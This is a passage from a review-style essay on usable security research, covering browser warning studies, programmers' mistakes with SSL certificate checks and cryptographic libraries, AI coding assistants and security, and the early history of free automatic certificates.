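Usable security research has also influenced government. University College London submitted a case study of this work to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. The case study quotes the government's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the university's research gave it "evidence and encouragement" to rewrite its password guidance. One of the university's papers had tested a limit of ten login attempts. The agency's statement is better evidence of influence than a citation count, because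 the agency made the change itself. But universities have an incentive to collect flattering testimonials for the REF, and "encouragement" suggests that some people at the agency already wanted to change the guidance.

Ortloff and colleagues count the growth of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, as a success for the field. People reported using it far more than they had ten years earlier. But a survey of habits can't show how much of this growth came from research and how much came from banks and websites starting to require it.

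Gorski and colleagues condensed usable security research into eight short principles to make it easier for programmers to use. They accept that the field has paid less attention to getting its findings into practice, and point out that many programmers lack the resources to run their own studies. The first principle, "bake it in", is to build protection in so that users need not do anything, as WhatsApp does with encryption. Another is that a decision experts can't automate is probably too hard for most users as well. A short list should help the people in Gutfleisch's interviews who had never heard of usable security, but it will help less where managers put functionality first.

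These replies show that usability research can change practice, mostly when someone with authority already has a reason to listen. Parkin would probably agree, and by 2026 others in the field were making similar criticisms. The organisers of SUP (2026), a workshop on surveillance and privacy held alongside SOUPS in Hanover, warned that usable privacy research may propose remedies that companies have little incentive to adopt.

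Another workshop, at SOUPS 2026, was about the field's impact. Its organisers wrote that too many projects end with a published paper, and that the field has no established way to find out whether anyone adopts its recommendations. They asked each participant for a short essay on the real-world impact of their work or, failing that, their "aspirations for future impact".

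## Browser warnings in the laboratory and in the field, 2007 to 2018

Browser warnings are one area where researchers have measured the real-world impact of their work. A browser shows a warning when it detects a possible attack but can't confirm it. A malware or phishing warning appears when a web address is on a list of known dangerous sites. A certificate warning appears when a site's certificate fails the browser's checks. This may mean someone on the network is impersonating the site, or only that its operator let the certificate expire.

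The user can then leave or continue. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people continue past, and the adherence rate is the share they obey. Laboratory studies from 2007 to 2009 suggested that most people click through certificate warnings. If people behave the same way at home, there is little point in asking them, and browsers should decide automatically.

### Three laboratory studies

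For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues recruited 67 customers of one bank, most of them students. Each participant sat alone at a laptop and logged in to the bank's website several times to look up trivial facts, such as whether the number of pennies in the account was odd or even. At the last three logins, the researchers planted increasingly obvious clues that the page might be a forgery.

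- They removed the "https" and the lock icon that indicate an encrypted connection. All 63 participants whose behaviour the researchers could confirm typed their passwords anyway.
- They removed the picture that each customer had chosen as a way to recognise the bank's real login page, and put up a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Of 60 participants, 58 logged in.
- They replaced the login page with a full-page certificate warning copied from Internet Explorer 7, which recommended closing the page. Of 57 participants, 30 clicked through and logged in.

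All participants encountered the clues in the same order, so the study can't show how well each would work on its own. The result is still evidence against the pictures, because the bank had repeatedly told its customers not to log in without them. Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, listed coverage of the draft paper in Wired, Slashdot and Computerworld more than two months before the conference.

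Researchers who test warnings have to hide what they are studying. They also have to make people feel under attack without endangering them, as Cranor put it in slides for a 2015 USENIX talk. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong pretended to study online shopping. Sixty participants used their own credit cards to buy cheap items, such as a box of paper clips, from Amazon and eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them an email that appeared to come from the shop, saying that the order would be cancelled unless they followed a link, which led to a fake login page.

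Twenty participants used Firefox 2, which covered the fake page with a warning and made them choose whether to continue. None entered personal information. Another 20 used Internet Explorer 7 with a similar full-page warning, and nine of them fell for the scam. Ten more saw a milder warning from the same browser, a small pop-up box that offered no choices. Nine of them fell for it, as did nine of the ten people who saw no warning. The pop-up could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident.

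Warnings that interrupted people worked fairly well, with 79% of participants obeying them. They worked even on people who didn't understand what was happening. About a third of those who obeyed still thought the email was real, so they believed their orders would now be cancelled. Two people never read the warning. They closed the window and clicked the link again four or five times before concluding that the website was broken, which kept their passwords safe.

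The results for certificate warnings were much worse. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 409 people, fewer than half of whom said they would continue past such a warning. When 100 participants then looked up information on websites in a laboratory, most of them continued past the warnings.

| Browser | Clicked through at their bank | Clicked through at the university library |
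|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

Firefox 3 required several clicks to get past the warning, and some participants found this so complicated that they asked to switch browsers. Its click-through rate was probably lower partly because some people wanted to continue but couldn't work out how.

Banks usually maintain their certificates carefully, so a warning on a bank's website is more likely to be real than one on a library's. Participants took only slightly more notice of the bank warning, and some thought attacks on banks were less likely. Fewer than half of the survey respondents could correctly explain a certificate warning in their own words, and one believed they were safe because they used a Mac.

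Cranor, a co-author of both studies, told SC Magazine that "computer security warnings are not an effective way of addressing computer security". In *SSL certificate warnings*, Wisniewski (2010) of the security company Sophos said the paper mostly made him wonder what the point of these warnings was.

### How the laboratory changed behaviour

People in a laboratory have agreed to complete a task, and they may assume that the researchers will protect them from harm. Schechter and colleagues tested part of this problem by dividing their bank customers into three groups. The first group used their own accounts. The second played a doctor with an invented account, and the third played the same doctor but also read that the doctor was concerned about keeping the password safe.

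At the warning page, 8 of 22 people using their own accounts logged in (36%), compared with 10 of 18 playing the doctor (56%) and 12 of 17 playing the security-conscious doctor (71%). Over the whole experiment, people with their own money at stake behaved significantly more securely than the two role-playing groups combined. Their difference from the ordinary doctors alone could have been due to chance, as could the security-conscious doctors' surprisingly poor results.

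The own-account group may have been even more careful than these figures suggest. The researchers excluded three of its members who said they had logged in at the warning page, because the computer had no record of those logins. Three other people refused to join the study, citing concerns about their banking data, and they would probably have been among the most cautious participants.

Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov (2011), in *On the Challenges in Usable Security Lab Studies*, repeated the laboratory part of "Crying Wolf" with a more representative sample. At the bank's website, 80% of participants using Firefox 3.5 and 72% of those using Internet Explorer 7 clicked through. In an exit survey, 46% said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. *The Lab Study Troubles* (LERSSE, 2011) reported that what participants did in the laboratory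 differed strongly from what they said they would do in everyday life. The researchers concluded that the laboratory setting had raised click-through rates in both their study and the original.

People who have just ignored a warning in front of a researcher have a motive to blame the laboratory, so the 46% may be too high. But their explanation fits the role-playing result, which did not depend on what people said about their own motives. The replication's click-through rate was 25 points higher than the original study's for Firefox, though in a slightly newer version, and 18 points lower for Internet Explorer. If two such similar experiments can differ this much, neither gives a reliable estimate of what people do at home.

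### Twenty-five million warnings

To measure how users responded to warnings in the field, researchers needed telemetry, the usage data that deployed software reports to its maker. For *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) added counters to Firefox and Chrome and recorded 25,405,944 warnings in about two months of ordinary browsing. They counted only warnings that users could dismiss.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
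|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed most of the warnings in five of the six categories. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which accounted for 16.7 million of the 25.4 million warnings. The rate at which users obeyed Firefox's certificate warning is less certain, because it is based on fewer than 11,000 warnings shown to people who had chosen to test a pre-release version.

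All the data came from people who had agreed to share it, which only about 1% of Firefox users had done. Akhawe and Felt suspected that these people click through warnings more often than others do. If so, the true clickthrough rates would be even lower.

Despite these figures, the laboratory studies may still have been right about the warnings they tested, because browser makers had changed most of those warnings by 2013, sometimes in response to the studies. Firefox's old certificate warning, for example, was a dialog box, and its replacement filled the whole page. Akhawe and Felt attribute the difference between the laboratory and field results partly to these changes and partly to the artificial setting of the laboratory, but we can't tell from their data how much each contributed.

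The 37-point gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings was harder to explain. Part of it arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site with a faulty certificate but visits another such site nine times. Her click-through rate is 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten), although she does the same thing in both.

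Chrome also did not let users continue past certificate errors on certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter. People might have been especially careful on these sites, but the warnings did not count towards Chrome's rate because users had no choice. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this exclusion could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

Some of the data suggested that people were paying attention. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired one. When Firefox users opened the last dialog box before continuing, they unticked the option to remember their decision 21.3% of the time, as if they still had doubts about the site.

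Many users also seemed to act in haste. Of the Chrome users who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and people clicked on "Help me understand" in only 1.6% of cases. Lack of technical knowledge does not seem to be the main reason people clicked through, because users of Linux and of pre-release browsers, who are probably more technically skilled than average, clicked through several kinds of warning more often than other people did.

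### Redesigning Chrome's warning

Felt's team at Google next tested how much of the gap came from the design of the warning. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014), they randomly assigned a small share of Chrome users to see either the usual certificate warning or one of six alternatives, including a near-exact copy of Firefox's warning. The experiment recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days in August 2013.

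Chrome users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's usual warnings and 56.1% of warnings copied from Firefox's design. The copy lacked Firefox's last dialog box, where about 15% of the people who reach it turn back. Allowing for that, the researchers estimated that design explained 12 to 20 percentage points of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates, or roughly a third to a half of it.

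The experiment also showed that several plausible ways to make a warning more effective did little or nothing. Psychologists had found that people behave more cooperatively near pictures of watching eyes, so the team added a drawing of either a policeman or a criminal staring at the user. The click-through rate was 68.9% with the policeman, slightly worse than with no picture, and 66.5% with the criminal. Removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's warning made no difference, and neither did restyling the page to look like a Google product. Adding a second click had almost no effect, since 98% of people who made the first click also made the second.

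For the next version, the team wanted people to understand the warning or, failing that, to obey it. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how they followed published advice on both goals. They replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with one short sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, such as passwords or credit cards. This lowered the text's reading level, by a standard formula, from eleventh grade to about sixth grade. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". They called this "opinionated design" because the layout shows people which choice the browser's makers recommend even if they don't read the text.

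The researchers tested the new text in both the old and new layouts to find out which of these changes mattered. Each version of the experiment included several thousand warnings.

| Text | Design | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the new design. The team's carefully rewritten text added 1.2 points. The yellow version did worse than the grey one, although the team had expected it to do better.

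Google released the grey version to everyone in Chrome 37 in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62%, and was still 61% several months later, so novelty does not explain the increase. The randomised experiment had already produced a similar rise, which makes this a strong case of research changing behaviour.

They had much less success with comprehension. The team collected 7,537 survey responses to the new text and that of four existing browser warnings. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email (correct), or the computer might get malware. The new text raised the share of correct answers to 49.2%, from 37.7% with Chrome's old text, but random guessing would have scored 50%.

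Felt and colleagues also asked respondents what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either Chrome text, only 18% chose the correct answer, bank statements, while more than 60% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. They attributed the low scores to conflicting advice. Researchers recommend that a warning be brief, simple and nontechnical, but also specific and complete, and one short paragraph can't be all of these.

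### Why clicking through is usually right

Higher adherence to warnings is an improvement only if obeying them makes people better off. If one certificate warning in 10,000 marked a real attack, the other 9,999 would be false alarms. This rate is hypothetical because the telemetry could not distinguish attacks from false alarms.

Even an accurate check can produce this ratio when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker intercepts one of 100 million encrypted connections, and the browser wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. Its false positive rate is only 0.01%, but users will see about 10,000 false warnings alongside the real one.

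Now suppose that a user who leaves a harmless site spends five minutes finding what she needs elsewhere. If users obey 10,000 warnings, they lose about 833 hours to 9,999 false alarms and avoid one attack. Clicking through is the better policy unless that attack would do its victim more harm than losing 833 hours.

Leaving a site after a warning is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, where p is the probability that the warning is real, L is the loss from an attack, and c is the loss from leaving a harmless site. When p is one in 10,000, L has to be more than 9,999 times c.

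Whether users should heed a certificate warning can depend on the website. If one in 100 warnings at a well-run bank's site is real, leaving is worthwhile when a real attack would cause more than about eight hours' trouble, as an emptied account easily could. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are real, so users should almost always obey them. Chrome's 23.2% click-through rate for malware warnings may therefore have been more worrying than its 70.2% rate for certificate warnings.

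The same arithmetic makes the Chrome redesign look less impressive. With the new warning, people left in about 25 more cases out of every 100. If one warning in 10,000 is real and people can't tell which, then for every attack the redesign prevents, it also makes people abandon 9,999 safe visits.

The researchers answered this kind of objection in two ways. They hoped that low click-through rates would push website operators to install valid certificates, which would reduce false warnings for everyone. They also pointed out that some people have far more to lose than the average user. Syrian internet users saw certificate warnings when their government allegedly intercepted connections to Facebook, and a dissident who clicked through could have ended up in prison. Because the browser can't identify dissidents, a design that protects them will also inconvenience many people who are in no danger.

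Reducing false warnings avoids this trade-off. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research which found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted websites triggered a false warning. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer and colleagues (2017) studied more than 300 million certificate errors that Chrome users met in ordinary browsing. They examined over 2,000 by hand, then wrote rules that automatically identified the cause of about two-thirds of the rest.

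More than half of the errors came from the user's device or network, not the website. If a computer's clock is wrong, for example, a valid certificate can appear expired. A general warning about attackers doesn't help this user, who needs to correct the clock. Acer's team changed Chrome to give more specific advice in such cases. The spread of automatic certificates later resolved many of the errors caused by website operators.

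### Habituation

Frequent false alarms also cause habituation, which means that people pay less attention to a warning they see often. Unlike a user who looks at a warning and decides it is probably false, a habituated user has stopped looking, so she may click through a rare real warning on her bank's website as quickly as all the others.

Habituation to one warning can also carry over to others that look similar. In the shopping study, Internet Explorer's phishing warning looked much like its certificate warning. Half of the people who saw the Internet Explorer phishing warning said they recognised it, compared with 20% of those who saw Firefox's more distinctive one. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it fully and more likely to ignore it. One participant said "Oh, I always ignore those" about a warning that had correctly flagged a phishing site.

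This is suggestive, but the study was small, and participants used the browser they already had, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The telemetry suggests the same thing. Chrome users clicked through half of their unknown-issuer warnings, the most common kind, in about 1.7 seconds, and took a second longer over expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue. But a certificate from an unknown issuer triggers a warning at every visit, so some users may have been returning to a site they had already decided to trust.

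Other evidence suggests that habituation was not the main problem by the mid-2010s. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, and adherence to the redesigned warning held steady for months. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had responded to a real warning. Users gave many reasons for obeying the warning or continuing past it, depending on the situation. The researchers looked for a dominant cause of bad decisions, such as habituation, and found none.

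The two findings are compatible, because habituation depends on how often people see a warning and whether it resembles others they ignore, and designers can influence both. Akhawe and Felt advised anyone planning a new warning to estimate how often it would appear. Chrome's designers reserved the full red background for malware and phishing warnings, so that people who had learned to dismiss certificate warnings would not mistake these more reliable warnings for them.

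### What each kind of study can show

Telemetry can count what people did in their ordinary lives, with their own accounts at risk. Combined with random assignment, it can also show which version of a warning changed their behaviour. The samples are large enough to detect that a drawing of a criminal made a difference of about one percentage point, which a laboratory study could not have measured.

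But researchers can learn little from telemetry alone about why people acted as they did or whether any harm followed. Google's data did not include the sites that triggered the warnings, so nobody could check whether the people who continued had been attacked. Some users who appeared to obey Chrome's new warning may have failed to find the hidden link and opened the same site in another browser. The team could not measure this directly, so it watched Chrome's help pages for complaints and found none about a missing link.

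In a small field test of a phishing warning, Yang, Chen and colleagues sent participants to fake survey sites. Almost everyone who saw the warning there typed an incorrect password, but when the researchers interviewed the participants, they found that only one had done so on purpose. Without the interviews, they might have thought that the warning had taught people to test suspicious sites with a false password.

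In their laboratory study, Egelman, Cranor and Hong had an experimenter in the room while participants thought aloud, so they could tell that people were dismissing Internet Explorer's pop-up with stray keystrokes without ever seeing it. A count of dismissals would have recorded these as decisions to ignore the warning. Laboratory studies are better for discovering how a design fails than for estimating how many people it will fail, because that number depends on how much people think they have to lose.

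Studies of other protections suggest that artificial settings distort behaviour without making the results worthless. *On the Ecological Validity of a Password Study* (Fahl et al., 2013) compared passwords that 645 people made up for a study with their real university passwords. A substantial minority behaved differently in the study, but the researchers considered study passwords a useful, if imperfect, guide to real ones.

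Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, asked 2,092 people how quickly they would install particular software updates, and compared the answers with records of more than 500,000 real updates. The differences between the answers and real behavior were mostly consistent, so researchers could correct for them. This was not true when respondents had to notice small differences in the wording of a message. Surveys may therefore be a poor way to choose between two versions of a warning. Chrome's new warning text had scored 11 points better than the old text in a survey, but it hardly changed what people did.

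## Programmers as the users who make security mistakes, 2012 to 2026

A browser warns its user when a certificate fails a check. Banking apps and online shops also connect to servers over SSL, the protocol behind HTTPS, but their programmers decide what happens when a check fails. If a programmer has switched the check off, a banking app will connect to a server impersonating the bank, and its users will see nothing unusual.

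In 1996, Zurko and Simon counted programmers among the neglected users of security software, but most researchers kept studying end users. That began to change in 2012, when two studies found the same mistakes in many programs. A careless user mostly endangers her own account, but a mistake in a library (ready-made code that other programs build on) endangers everyone who uses any of those programs.

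### Software that never checked whom it was talking to

In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues placed a simulated attacker between programs and the servers they connect to. The attacker presented certificates it had signed itself, and a genuine certificate that belonged to a different website. The programs that connected anyway included Chase bank's Android app, several online shopping carts, and the software from Amazon and PayPal that shops used to send them customers' payment details.

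The underlying SSL libraries were mostly correct. Georgiev and colleagues blamed the libraries' programming interfaces, the commands and settings through which a programmer uses a library. In cURL, a popular library for fetching data, one setting controlled whether the name on a certificate had to match the website's name. It looked like an on/off switch but took a number. The default, 2, required a match, while 1 only required the certificate to contain some name.

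Amazon's programmers tried to turn on the name check in their library by setting it to "true", but the software converted "true" to 1, which turned the check off. PayPal's library had skipped all checks until April 2012, when an update intended to fix this introduced the same mistake. Both libraries would have checked the name if the programmers had left the setting alone.

Georgiev and colleagues called this interface "almost perversely bad". Within days of the conference, Daniel Stenberg, cURL's main developer, discussed the criticism on the project's mailing list in a post titled *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, after the paper (Stenberg, 2012). The next month's version of cURL rejected the value 1 and kept the safe default, and later versions treat 1 as 2. Programmers who write "true" now get the behavior they intended, even if they haven't read the paper or the manual.

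The other study of 2012 examined 13,500 popular free Android apps. *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2013) reports that 1,074 of them (8%) contained code that accepted any certificate, or accepted a valid certificate for the wrong site. Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations* quoted the security researcher Jon Oberheide, who pointed out that some of this code might never run, for example if an app used it only in a test mode.

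Fahl's team avoided this problem in its next study by attacking iPhone apps while they were running. Of 697 apps that used SSL, 98 (14%) gave sensitive information to the attacker. Apple reviews every app before selling it, but had not caught these flaws.

### Why programmers switched off the check

Fahl and colleagues contacted 78 developers of vulnerable apps, and 14 agreed to an interview. Five had switched off the certificate check during development, because their test servers used certificates that no authority had signed, and had then forgotten to switch it back on. Others had copied code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to get rid of an error message. Most answers there explained how to disable the check without saying that this was dangerous.

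One developer did test the app after hearing about the problem. He recorded its network traffic, saw that it was encrypted, and replied that he could not see what was wrong. But an app that accepts any certificate may be encrypting its data for an attacker.

Three months after the warnings, only 21 of the 78 had fixed their apps, and the researchers had personally helped nine of those. Fahl and colleagues concluded that neither education nor simpler libraries would solve the problem, and proposed that programmers not write this code at all. Instead, the phone's operating system would check every certificate, and a programmer with unusual needs would state them in a settings file. She could turn off the check for her app only on her own test phone, so her customers would still be safe if she forgot to turn it back on.

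### Where programmers look for answers

To find out whether copied code was to blame, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 Android programmers, most of them students, four short tasks, including storing a user's password on the phone and connecting to a server whose certificate had the wrong name. Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. The researchers divided the participants into four roughly equal groups and controlled what each group could read.

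| Allowed sources | Working solutions | Secure solutions among these |
|---|---|---|
| Official Android documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Two books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Any source | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |

People using Stack Overflow completed 67% of their tasks, compared with 40% for people using the official documentation. Each group wrote 18 secure working solutions, but the Stack Overflow group also wrote 17 insecure ones, against 3 in the other group. Stack Overflow seems to have helped people finish tasks they would otherwise have abandoned, but often with insecure code. An employer with a deadline may still prefer it, since insecure code can be sold as long as it works.

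Participants who could use any source usually started with the official documentation, then copied from Stack Overflow as time ran out. The same researchers surveyed 295 Android developers, who usually turned to search engines and Stack Overflow for help. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) therefore looked at reordering search results so that programmers would see secure examples first.

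Professional experience did not improve security much. The 14 participants who had worked as programmers completed more tasks than the others, but on average 69% of their working solutions were secure, compared with 66% for everyone else. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the flaws in Amazon's and PayPal's libraries also came from professionals. Expert programmers are rarely experts in cryptography, and they need usable tools for the same reasons as anyone else.

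### Ten principles and a test of them

In 2016 the cryptographer Matthew Green and the usability researcher Matthew Smith turned this conclusion into advice for people who design security libraries. Their article, *Developers Are Not the Enemy!*, gives ten principles. Its title is adapted from that of Adams and Sasse's paper on passwords.

1. Build cryptography into ordinary programming interfaces, so that most programmers never have to handle it directly.
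2. Make the interface powerful enough to meet programmers' other requirements as well as security.
3. Make it easy to learn without expertise in cryptography.
4. Fit the way programmers already work.
5. Make it easy to use even without documentation.
6. Make it hard to misuse, and make misuse cause visible errors.
7. Choose defaults that are safe and unambiguous.
8. Provide a mode for testing.
9. Make the resulting code easy to read and maintain.
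10. Help with messages to end users, or handle them entirely.

A testing mode would have prevented the mistake that five of Fahl's interviewees made. cURL's default was safe, but its setting was easy to misuse, and misuse caused no visible problem.

Encrypting a message shows how much an interface can matter. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a "mode" determines how it treats successive blocks. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption, and an eavesdropper can see where a message repeats. In the pseudocode below, the first interface resembles PyCrypto, at the time the most popular cryptographic library for Python. The second resembles NaCl, a library whose designers tried to leave programmers as few decisions as possible.

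```
# Interface 1: the programmer chooses, or gets an unsafe default
cipher = new_cipher("AES", key)          # no mode given, so ECB
secret = cipher.encrypt(message)

# Interface 2: one safe operation
box    = SecretBox(key)                  # no cipher or mode to choose
secret = box.encrypt(message, nonce)     # nonce: a number used only once
```

Both versions run without errors and produce output that looks random. A programmer could discover the flaw in the first only if she already knew about modes. The second can still go wrong if she uses the same nonce twice, but she can't choose a bad cipher or mode.

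In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues tested whether interfaces designed for ease of use help programmers write secure code. They emailed more than 50,000 Python programmers and randomly assigned each participant to one of five libraries. The 256 who finished were unpaid volunteers, and probably keener than most programmers. On tasks with a single secret key, the odds that a working solution was secure were about 11 times higher with PyNaCl, the Python version of NaCl, than with PyCrypto. They were 19 times higher with cryptography.io and 25 times higher with Keyczar, both also designed for ease of use.

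Despite Keyczar's success, participants using it completed only 14% of the tasks that involved key pairs. Many complained about its documentation, and one commented that it was bad and its authors should feel bad. Participants rated PyCrypto, which had many options and better documentation, as more usable. A programmer free to choose might well have given up on Keyczar, the safest library, and gone back to PyCrypto, the least safe.

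Simple libraries also caused trouble when they lacked a feature participants needed. PyNaCl had no function for protecting a stored key with a password, so participants invented their own methods, often insecure ones. Checking a certificate was the hardest task. Only 22% of attempts worked, and none was secure.

### Believing that it worked

In 78 of the 396 working solutions in this experiment (about a fifth), the programmer wrongly believed the code was secure. Whitten and Tygar had described the underlying problem in 1999, which is that a security system gives its user little feedback. Programmers find most bugs because something visibly fails, but insecure encryption still encrypts and decrypts data.

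The gap was larger in an experiment with OpenSSL, the library behind much of the web's encryption. Matyas reports in *Two lessons from usable security and its experiments* that 87 people at a research booth in 2017 tried to create and check certificates. Of these, 87% thought they had succeeded, but only 45% had. The default settings strongly affected the results, and even the names of the manual pages confused people.

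OpenSSL's maintainers accepted two changes that came out of this experiment, and a third after a follow-up in which 75 people tried to interpret certificate errors. The researchers then rewrote the error explanations to say what each error means, how dangerous it is and what to do. Of 180 people who compared the new text with the old, 89% preferred it, though this does not show that they would write safer code. Server administrators deal with the same certificates, and often the same error messages.

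Programmers may also not attempt security unless asked. In a qualitative study, Naiakshina and colleagues (2017) had 20 computer science students write code that registers users and stores their passwords. Safe storage means putting each password through a slow one-way function together with a random value, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read the passwords. The researchers told only half of the students to store the passwords securely, and none of the others stored them securely. This may be partly because the exercise put no real passwords at risk, but an employer who specifies only what the software should do may get the same result.

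### Making mistakes hard to write

In 2016, Google added a system to Android 7 much like the one Fahl and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. Developers could change how their apps checked certificates in a settings file instead of writing custom code, and settings they relaxed for testing had no effect in the version customers downloaded. The similarity does not prove that Google took the idea from the paper. Google Play also began rejecting apps with unsafe certificate code.

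Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, examined 1,335,322 free apps to see how well this had worked. Only 99,212 of them (7%) had a custom settings file. Of the files the researchers could analyse, 89% made the app less secure than Android's defaults, and fewer than 1% restricted which certificates the app would trust. Use of the file rose sharply around the release of Android 9, which blocked unencrypted connections by default, so it is likely that many programmers were using the file to allow these connections again.

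The default still protected most apps whose developers never changed it. But Google had left the old programming interface in place, and 5,511 of 15,000 apps still contained unsafe code for checking certificates. Oltrogge and colleagues submitted deliberately vulnerable apps to Google Play and found that the store caught only trivial cases. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) describes apps in which one piece of code, sometimes from a third-party library, replaces the certificate check for the whole app.

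Google has gone further with its own software, where it can forbid the unsafe option. In SQL injection, a common attack on websites, the attacker types a database command into a form. If the website pastes that text into its own command, the database runs both. Google's safe libraries accept only commands of a special type, which programmers can build only from text they wrote in the program. Code that pastes in a visitor's text does not compile, so the programmer finds out about the mistake within seconds and never has to remember the rule. Specialists review the few cases that need an exception.

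Programming languages can rule out mistakes in the same way. In C and C++, a program can read or write memory that it should not touch, and attackers exploit these errors to take over phones. The compiler for a newer language, Rust, rejects most code that could do this. Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust and other safe languages, and left most of the old code unchanged. By its figures, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The yearly number of memory errors had also fallen from 223 to 85 by 2022, so their share did not shrink just because other kinds of vulnerability became more common.

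Google also reported in 2025 that its programmers had to withdraw changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Google was evaluating its own choice of language, and its Rust and C++ code may do different jobs. But the figures may still give even managers who put functionality first a reason to adopt Rust.

Most organisations can't do what Google did. Android developers work for thousands of companies, and if a safe default stops their app from reaching an advertiser's unencrypted server, they will look for the setting that turns the default off. Some of Fahl's interviewees knew their code was risky but kept it because their customers wanted to use self-signed certificates. A clearer interface would not have changed their minds. Das Chowdhury, Hallett and colleagues (2021) object to comparing developers with end users, and argue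 in *Developers are Neither Enemies Nor Users* that security researchers should treat developers as collaborators.

### AI coding assistants

Many programmers who once searched Stack Overflow now ask an AI assistant to write the code. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then gave 14 of them a programming task to do with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions did not mention security, but every task contained a security problem that a careful programmer might notice.

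Two of the 14 participants noticed a security problem. One, who was building a profile page, saw that the assistant's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any more security concerns and learned of an attack he had not considered. At least 12 participants didn't mention security in their first prompt, though they had talked about it minutes earlier. The paper gives the number who did mention it as zero in one place and implies two in another. Participants who had started their careers before AI assistants existed did no better than those who had always used them.

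Bappy and colleagues conclude that programmers using assistants think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it, and that this thinking competes with time pressure. Their interviews support this, but the study had no comparison group working without an assistant. Programmers also overlooked security before these tools existed. In the Android experiment, participants thinking aloud did not mention security in 79% of their tasks.

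Bappy and colleagues review earlier experiments that provide more direct evidence of harm. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot produced in high-risk situations was exploitable. Both studied much weaker models than those of late 2026, so their rates are out of date. Newer models may add protections without being asked, which would reduce the harm when programmers don't mention security.

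Some of the engineers had developed precautions, such as a template that adds security requirements to every request. A template works like a default because the programmer has to think of it only once. Bappy and colleagues found that neither employers nor toolmakers supported these habits, so each engineer had to invent them alone. Safe libraries and languages depend less on such habits. The Rust compiler, for example, applies the same checks whether an assistant or a person wrote the code.

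## Free automatic certificates and the spread of HTTPS, 2014 to 2026

Until late 2015, a website's operator usually had to pay for the certificate that browsers and apps check, and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority announced in November 2014 and open to the public from December 2015, made certificates free and let software install them.

### Getting a certificate before 2015

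In 2015, a small shop owner who wanted to offer HTTPS first had to choose a certificate authority. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, lists what five large ones charged that year for a one-year certificate covering a single domain. The prices ranged from $69 to $399 and averaged $178. Many authorities bundled in extras such as security scans, which made the offers hard to compare.

Bob then typed commands to generate a key pair and a "certificate signing request", a block of text containing his public key and domain name. He sent it to the authority, paid, followed instructions to prove that he controlled the domain, and waited, sometimes for days. When the certificate arrived, he had to install it along with the intermediate certificates that link it to an authority browsers trust, and edit his server's settings. About a year later, he had to repeat the process. Operators failed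 to renew about a fifth of certificates in time. A 2013 scan of the web found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site.

Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, watched 28 computer science students each try to secure a company's web server in two hours, well enough to pass an audit. The researchers had chosen them for their high scores on a quiz about server administration, and 17 had already worked as administrators. A mock certificate authority issued certificates free and immediately.

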